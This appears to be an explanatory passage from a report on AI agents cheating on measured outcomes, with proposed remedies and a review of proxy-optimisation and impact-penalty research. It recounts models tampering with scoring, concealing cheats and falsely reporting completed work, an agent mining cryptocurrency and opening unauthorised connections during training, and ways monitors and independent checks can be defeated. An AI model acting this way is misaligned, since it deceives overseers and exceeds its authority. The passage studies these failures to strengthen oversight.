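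The model often recognised that its behaviour was unwanted. When METR showed it one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When METR presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though it may have realised that the scenario was artificial. The human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one case in which a person did anything similar. On rare occasions, people also tampered with the time measurement by starting their clock late.

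At that time the cheating was easy to spot because o3 usually described it openly. Later models have been less open about it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR test in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task's scope and some form of concealment. METR searched specifically for such cases, so these figures don't show how often they occur.

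### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

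| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are too wide to rank models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger than that interval, so an operator can avoid a lot of cheating by choosing a different model. Even 0.8% may be too much for an agent that works unattended. If that rate carried over to an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day, it would cheat on eight of them.

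These rates cover more than measurement tampering, because Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary to reach a real result. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The reading of free space was accurate. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

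Estimates of cheating depend heavily on who looks for it and how. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. It cites an audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The figures have different denominators and come from different models, which explains some of the gap. NIST also warns that its transcript-review software may have missed cases, although people confirmed each one it reported.

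### Reports that the system contradicts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers used six agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had its own email account, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual machine. The agents ran on the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

In several of the 11 cases the team describes, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed it had not. Some agents said they had deleted confidential information that remained accessible. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after some discussion it reset its local email client and announced that the reset was complete. It lost access to its mail and had not properly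 checked that the secret was gone.

These are false self-reports, because the agents left the evidence intact for anyone to find. The agents may not have been trying to deceive, since an agent can issue a command and wrongly assume that it worked. The study set out to show that such failures occur, and did not estimate how often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a rough rate. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 170 of 8,600 real coding sessions, or about 2%, and some claimed approval that a reviewing agent had not given.

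Whoever checks an outcome-level limit should not rely on the agent's own account of its work. If the limit is "no customer data left on this disk", they have to inspect the disk.

### A firewall that caught unlisted resource use

Outside instruments can reveal things that nobody set them up to measure. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's ROME model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team learned of this activity from the firewall rather than from the training curves it used to follow the model's progress.

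The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, neither of which was part of its tasks.

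Nobody had set a limit on mining, so a list of outcome variables drawn up beforehand would probably have missed it. The firewall caught it because it monitored all traffic leaving the servers, whatever the purpose, and because the agent did not control the firewall. Mining also requires outside communication. If the agent had used the same processors for a private calculation and sent nothing out, the firewall would not have detected it.

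The team also needed accurate training logs to connect the firewall traffic to the agent. If the agent had been able to edit those logs, the team would have known that something was wrong but might have kept looking for an attacker.

### Readings outside the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to keep the instruments where the agent can't alter them, as Anthropic does with the proxy that labels agents' requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, each agent could edit its own instructions and memory files, so an owner who checked those files to find out what the agent had done was relying on records the agent could change. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for the isolated environments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains agents. Access rules protect the logs and internal communication channels, even from an agent with full administrator rights inside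 its environment. The paper says such controls "address only part of the problem".

Fixing an instrument is usually better than punishing an agent for exploiting it. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then repairing them. In the server example, a repair means the agent loses more than 5 points by altering the list, while a penalty gives it more reason to lower q.

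Stricter instructions can also change how agents cheat. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more.

Securing a measurement against tampering doesn't make it cover more. Suppose the company stops using the agent's list and takes its server count from the cloud provider. The agent could pay a contractor to run the extra work on six of the contractor's machines. The provider's count would be accurate and secure, but it would leave out those six machines. An agent that knows exactly which accounts the count covers can plan around it, while the company may not realise that coverage matters. A search for tampering wouldn't reveal the problem, because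 nobody has tampered with anything.

### Several independent readings

If there is more than one reading, an agent that tampers must falsify all of them or risk a contradiction. If k checks work independently and each catches the tampering with probability q, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Three such checks that each catch 80% of cases would together miss 0.8%.

Checks are rarely that independent. Let c be the probability that the agent finds one weakness that defeats every check. The probability of missing the tampering is then

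c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ.

If c is 10%, three checks miss 10.7% of cases, and ten checks still miss 10%. The auditor's three readings in Redwood's stories, which come from the website, the telephone call and the transaction records, all concern one account at one bank. An agent that understands the bank's record-keeping better than the auditor does is more likely to know what the three have in common. It can also make the false readings agree, which removes the contradictions that Redwood's best method on those stories learned from.

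METR's work shows how hard it is to tell what several checks have missed. METR searched one set of runs in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The model found four cases of cheating and the score inspection found three. Two cases were found by both, so METR knew of five in total. If the methods were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which leaves one case that both missed. This estimate is rough because there are so few cases. It is also too low if subtle cheating tends to escape both methods, and the overlap can't be used to check whether it does.

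Companies increasingly use AI agents to check other agents, and these reviewers may share weaknesses too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing them, so the results don't show that cheating spreads to reviewers. They do suggest that companies should keep rejected cheats out of any record their other agents can read.

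An evaluator can also add checks that the agent doesn't know about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect reliably whether the agent takes them, because both people and language models can misjudge a transcript. This stops working once the agent recognises that the opportunities were planted. OpenAI already acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, limits what can be concluded from its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

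Agents are not yet far more capable than their overseers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a study of internal models at four large AI companies that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. But according to Futurism, METR's researchers did not think the models could hide such activity on a large scale.

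### Counterparties' records

As with purchases under AP2, a counterparty (the other side of a transaction, such as a shop or a lender) has its own reasons to keep accurate records, and the agent usually can't edit them. If the procurement agent reports spending $4,000 but its suppliers' invoices add up to $8,000, the company has good evidence of a false reading without inspecting the agent.

Many outcomes, such as deleted workloads, have no counterparty, and nobody outside the company records how an agent used processors the company already owned. A counterparty may also gain from a false record. For example, a supplier that wants to keep an agent's business might agree to split one large order into several small ones, and its invoices would then match the agent's account.

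An agent that understands the company's bookkeeping could do all its improper business with firms that the company doesn't know about. Bank records would show payments to these firms, but not promises to pay them later. When the procurement agent signs its three-year lease in March, the leasing company records the debt correctly on the same day. But the employer couldn't see that record before the first payment in June unless it knew which company to ask.

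## What happens to the variables left off the list

The procurement agent stayed within every limit when it cancelled the maintenance contract on the backup system, but the cancellation had an effect that wasn't on the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent that keeps improving the listed variables is certain to run down the others until its principal is worse off overall.

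### A world with more attributes than the list

In the model, a state of the world, s, consists of L numbers called attributes, and the principal wants more of each. The agent's objective depends on only J of them, where J < L, so it is a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what the principal wants. Utility, U(s), is the principal's overall satisfaction with state s. The function C(s) represents limited resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Both functions rise with every attribute, so increasing any attribute satisfies the principal more but also uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

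Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement quality because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

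| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare attention used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains lost again | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy tracks utility until the third row. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. The trade-off is worst in the last step, which raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers the designers' utility by 1.9.

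### Why the other attributes fall

If the agent settled in a state where diversity was still above its floor, it could reduce diversity slightly and use the user attention this freed to raise revenue. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the original state can't be the maximum. The agent can therefore settle only where every unlisted attribute is at its floor.

This doesn't yet prove that the principal loses, because the extra revenue might be worth more than the lost diversity. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is that, for any utility level u, the states that resources allow with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below u. This tends to be true when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources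 than the one before. The second condition is that at least one unlisted attribute has a floor low enough for the chosen u. Utility then ends up no higher than u, however low u is.

1. Take all the possible states with utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Call this score P.
2. Starting from that state, lower an unlisted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The floor has to be low enough to allow this. The new state scores more than P.
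3. An agent that pushes the proxy towards its maximum must therefore pass P at some point.
4. No state with utility of u or more scores above P, so once the agent has passed P, utility is below u.

The argument holds whatever methods the agent uses and whichever attributes are listed, as long as at least one is left off.

### When the listed variables are limits

The theorem concerns an agent that always gains from improving the listed variables. A limit alone doesn't reward an agent for going further below it. If the procurement agent has spent $3,000 of its $5,000, it gains nothing by cutting its spending to $2,000, so it has no reason to cancel the backup contract. A reason to cancel would come from the task the agent has to finish within the limit, or from a reward for staying well below it.

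Suppose an agent must make 100 units of a product. A clean process costs $10 a unit. A dirty process costs $4 a unit, and each unit made this way does one unit of harm to a river, which nobody has listed. If the agent makes d units with the dirty process, it spends

10 × (100 − d) + 4d = 1,000 − 6d dollars.

To stay within a cap of B dollars, the agent must do d ≥ (1,000 − B) / 6 units of harm. With a cap of $1,000 it can finish the task without doing any harm, but with a cap of $700 it must do at least 50 units. Between $1,000 and $400, each $6 reduction in the cap raises the minimum harm by one unit. Below $400, the agent can't finish the task.

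How much harm the agent does also depends on what it wants besides finishing the task.

| Agent | Harm under a $1,000 cap | Harm under a $700 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm if it can | 0 | 50 |
| Has no preference between the processes | Anything from 0 to 100 | Anything from 50 to 100 |
| Also tries to save money | 100 | 100 |

Tightening the cap on dollars makes the unlisted effect worse when the agent avoids harm, but changes nothing when the agent saves money, since that agent spends $400 under either cap. The company's bank reports all these totals correctly, but the total looks best when the river is in the worst condition.

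Whether the tighter cap is a mistake depends on how much the harm costs people downstream. The clean process costs $6 more per unit, so if a unit of harm costs them only $2, the dirty process is cheaper overall. If it costs them $20, lowering the cap from $1,000 to $700 saves the company $300 but costs the people downstream $1,000.

The quota matters as much as the cap. An agent that is allowed to deliver fewer than 100 units can make 70 clean ones for $700 and report that the money ran out. A principal who sets a tight cap should say whether the agent may fall short of the quota.

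A tighter cap can also reduce harm that isn't on the list if the harmful option costs more than the alternatives. For example, a cap low enough to rule out the DN42 agent's large servers would have partly protected the volunteers from its scan.

### Paying for only some of the work

Economists found the same problem in contracts with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

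In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on the effort spent on each. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and other teaching not at all. The best bonus for an extra hour of basic-skills teaching is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the school of another hour of basic-skills teaching, and B₂ is the value of another hour of other teaching. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes, and their ratio is how many hours of other teaching each extra hour on basic skills displaces. The bonus should equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the other work it displaces.

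If an hour of basic-skills teaching is worth $10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth $16 an hour, the best bonus is $2. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$6, but in practice the best bonus is zero because a teacher can easily lower test scores on purpose. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the bonus should be more than $10. More accurate tests of basic skills wouldn't change any of these figures, because the formula already assumes a perfect test.

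Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind financial risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how careful the contractor is, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The homeowner can therefore ask for some care and some speed, but any bonus for speed makes the contractor put all the effort into speed.

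Like the contractor on a fixed wage, an agent with a $1,000 cap and no reward for saving loses nothing by following an instruction to use the clean process. A reward of one cent for every dollar saved makes each dirty unit worth six cents more to the agent than a clean one, so if it cares only about its reward, it will make all 100 units with the dirty process. The weaker incentive is better here, but only if the agent follows instructions that it has no financial reason to follow, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people do.

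Their evidence from business fits the theory, though it may have other explanations. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A manager who doesn't own the restaurant has less reason to look after its long-term value, so a large sales bonus could lead the manager to neglect it.

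They suggest two other remedies. The first is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. A company could have one agent look for low prices and another, with no reward for saving, decide what to buy. The second remedy is to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to measure. In the factory, this means banning the dirty process, which is an action-level permission and works only if somebody knows about it in advance.

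### Whether attributes compete

The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records a concern about whether the paper's results apply to real settings. One reason for doubt is the paper's assumption that every attribute draws on the same resources. The procurement agent can't free up money by making the office's tap water worse, so it has no reason to do so, even though nobody listed water quality. Some savings also help unlisted attributes, such as when the agent reduces the company's electricity use by switching off idle servers.

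But savings of that kind run out, and the agent can then save more only by taking something from elsewhere. A more capable agent will find more harmless savings, but also more ways to sacrifice unlisted variables for money. The water is safe only because the agent cannot affect it.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that unlisted attributes fall to their floors but argues that disaster need not follow. In Neth's example, the principal's utility is x + y, the agent maximises x alone, and the possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither number below zero. The agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the principal started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if the principal started with 2 of each. The floor limits the loss, and the theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough.

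Neth also argues that compactness is too strict. It excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although an agent could clearly do harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get. Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unlisted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The agent drives every unlisted attribute to its floor, so when Actual Balance holds, it must leave the principal worse off than at the start.

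This condition is easier to apply than compactness. For each thing missing from the list, the company can ask whether any saving would make up for losing it completely. The answer is probably yes for the office's fresh flowers but probably no for working backups, so the backups belong on the list.

### Whether the agent ever stops

The theorem describes what happens if the agent optimises completely, but not how long the harm takes. In the website example, an agent that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would have produced the best possible result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that errors in training prevent models from satisfying their objectives perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is otherwise about catastrophic failures, notes that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the real goal.

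Imperfect optimisation is less reassuring when the harmful option is easy to find. The factory agent only has to compare two prices to choose the dirty process for all 100 units.

It is also less reassuring as agents improve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would probably do little damage, because the company wouldn't accept its code.

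Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. If a designer describes one safe outcome in full, the agent usually can't reach it, so the objective also has to identify safe alternatives. If p is one in a million, the designer needs about a million times D, which soon becomes impractical.

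The basic theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, which is far from true of ordinary human preferences. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the requirement can still be enormous. They acknowledge that most current systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise an objective afterwards, and leave open whether such systems are safe.

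Their other main result, which is more encouraging, is that even an objective containing little information can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard, for example because its training keeps its behaviour close to that of an earlier model. An outcome-level limit might help similarly by restricting what the agent can reach, but the choice of limit matters, as the factory example shows. A cap on dollars removes the expensive options, which may include the safe ones.

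### Complete lists with the wrong weights

Adding the missing variable to the agent's objective may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

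Cross and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can lower the principal's utility to a given level exactly when some efficient state gives the principal that little utility. An efficient state is one where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They show that a harmful set of weights exists, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce it.

Suppose each unit the factory makes with the dirty process costs people downstream $20, but the company tells the agent to count that harm as $5. The dirty process then appears to cost $9 a unit and the clean one $10, so the agent still makes all 100 units with the dirty process. This saves the company $600 and does $2,000 of damage. The agent would have chosen the clean process if the company had told it to count the harm as anything above $6.

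If the company sets a limit on harm, it doesn't need to put an exact price on harm. With a limit of 10 units of harm, the agent can make 100 units for $940. If the company also caps spending at $700, the agent can make only 76 units. The conflict between the two limits and the quota is now visible, and a person can decide which to relax. When harm was not on the list, the agent could meet the cap and the quota without anyone noticing the conflict.

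Small rewards for the wrong thing can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward for the final goal and a slight one for an intermediate step. In its main example, the agent stays at the intermediate step forever, because reaching the final goal commits it to a long period with little reward. Saving money is usually an intermediate step too, since a company saves it to spend on something else. An agent with even a small reward for unspent budget may therefore put saving ahead of the work.

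### Changing the list as the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the principal should replace the list at regular intervals. Their method depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility the principal gains by spending one more unit of resources on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

On the website, the sensitivity to attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being have about 0.08, so the designers have listed the right pair. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the agent. If it continues to the fourth row of the table, diversity and well-being have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two have 0.07, so the designers should list diversity and well-being instead.

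The method improves utility if the agent doesn't waste resources, the principal updates the list often enough, and the agent accepts each new list. If a list remains reliable within a distance r of the current state and the agent changes the world at speed v, the principal has to review the list at least once every r/v units of time. An agent that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

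Neth objects that a principal who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly needs a proxy. A less demanding approach is to stop the agent when things get worse overall. But the damage may appear late, or something other than the agent may have caused it. If the factory makes 100 dirty units a month and the river shows no damage for a year, the factory will have made 1,200 dirty units before anyone has a reason to stop the agent.

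### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy requires the agent to keep every unlisted attribute at its current level. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain for the principal. In the factory example, the agent would have to leave the river as it found it, so it would use only the clean process. A $700 cap would then reduce the company's output by 30 units instead of harming the river.

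The paper also proves that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review, the principal lists the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent trades one for the other while keeping the rest constant. The proof needs the assumptions of both methods, including an agent that can hold constant things its principal never mentioned. An impact penalty is meant to avoid that difficulty by penalizing the agent for changes to the world in general, so nobody has to think of the river beforehand.

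## Penalising any large change to the world

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires an agent to hold constant everything its principal never mentioned, so the agent needs some general idea of what it should leave alone. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote about a similar difficulty in 1969, which AI researchers call the frame problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes it as having to specify both what should change and what should stay the same. The list of things that should stay the same is endless. For example, a program can't infer that the walls keep their colour from a rule that pushing a box moves it.

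Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use the term "negative side effects" for damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room. If its designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't add one for every possible disruption. They suggest penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of change. Such a budget would limit the agent by outcome and cover effects nobody had listed.

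"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that side effects will be harmful on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. An agent that disrupts this arrangement without considering what people want is more likely to make it worse than better.

### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty meant to work even for an AI far more powerful than people. The AI maximises

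U = u − μR.

Here u is the AI's score on the task, R is the penalty for its impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. The task score has a maximum that the AI can easily get close to, while the penalty has no upper limit, so a huge impact should never be worth it.

The penalty compares two futures. In one, a signal travels down a wire and switches the AI on (event X). In the other, something blocks the signal and the AI stays off (¬X). A list of millions or billions of variables describes each future, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all these variables, then

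R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |.

Most of the variables don't matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them.

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody else has to measure the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI able to modify its own prediction software might change what the penalty measures.

Chaotic effects are another problem, since any action changes the future in many small ways, and some of these grow. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to an undecided voter, who votes for Alice partly because of them, and Alice wins by one vote. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because almost anything could have tipped such a close election. A measure that compares probabilities wouldn't count it, because if Alice had a 50% chance before breakfast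 whether or not the AI was on, the difference is zero.

That answer depends partly on the AI being unable to predict the result. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent with a very good physics model could foresee how its ordinary movements would change the weather. A penalty that doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones would then discourage it from moving at all.

Choosing the variables is also difficult. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which depends on whether the AI is on, although it could include a whole county's. A long list also exposes a weakness in the formula. Suppose 30 of the variables behave like independent coin tosses, which gives about a billion equally likely combinations, and the AI makes one coin always land heads. Half of the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. Each probability changes by about one in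 a billion, so the penalty is only about one in a billion. Adding up all the changes would give 1, half the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work, and a sum like this looks necessary.

### Relative reachability

Later proposals replaced the list of variables with the options that remain open to the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start by defining how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

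Reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve.

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max( Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0 ).

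The sum covers every state y in the set S of all possible states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole. Gains in reachability for some states don't offset losses for others.

Some earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to its starting state. One irreversible action incurred the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to avoid breaking the next 99.

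Relative reachability improves on this, but its penalty for each further piece of damage can shrink quickly. Suppose the only thing that varies in a room is whether each of 100 vases is whole or broken, and ignore the discount. Breaking the first vase rules out half of all states, so it adds 0.5 to the penalty. The second rules out half of the remainder and adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that has broken ten vases therefore has very little reason to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if somebody chose suitable weights.

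### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses these formulas:

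penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

final reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale.

The number λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the procurement agent can save money either by cancelling the backup contract, which also deletes the stored copies, or by switching off some idle servers. Cancelling the contract saves more, so it earns a task reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for switching off the servers. The table shows how well the agent could do on three auxiliary goals after each action.

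| | Do nothing | Cancel backups | Switch off servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an old set of accounts | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Run a large calculation | 6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Furnish a meeting room | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Final reward when λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Without a penalty, the agent would cancel the backups. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, it switches off the servers instead, although nobody has listed backups as something to protect. If λ is below about 0.36, the agent still cancels the backups.

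The result depends heavily on the first auxiliary goal. With only the other two, the scale would be 12, and the agent would earn 0.94 for cancelling the backups and 0.88 for switching off the servers. Random goals therefore protect the backups only if enough of them depend on old files. Turner and colleagues argue that serious damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as when a factory robot breaks a machine that could have made several products. The penalty for cancelling the contract would also be much smaller if the agent could renew it the next day and get the copies back, because AUP barely penalises actions that are easy to reverse.

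The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects people to shut it down becomes more able to pursue almost any goal if it prevents the shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Results in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, and the agent can't get it back out. Turner and colleagues used this test and four others.

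| Test | What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Keep the box out of the corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Avoid bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Leave its off-switch working | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Let a pallet reach the person waiting for it | Pass | Pass | Pass |

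The AUP agent in the table could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model failed the Correction test. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in the Options test.

Relative reachability failed two tests here because the first version by Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, and ignored gains. Their later version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In their experiments, both this version and AUP passed three tests involving a box, a vase and a plate of sushi. They tried only the older comparisons on an off-switch test. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch when the comparison was with never having acted, while agents penalised for gains as well left it alone.

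These results show that the formulas can produce the intended behaviour, but the researchers built several of the tests to expose faults they already knew about. Passing the Correction test also falls well short of controlling a powerful agent. In a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and does not claim to have a method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

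### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the agent can disturb without gaining or losing points. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

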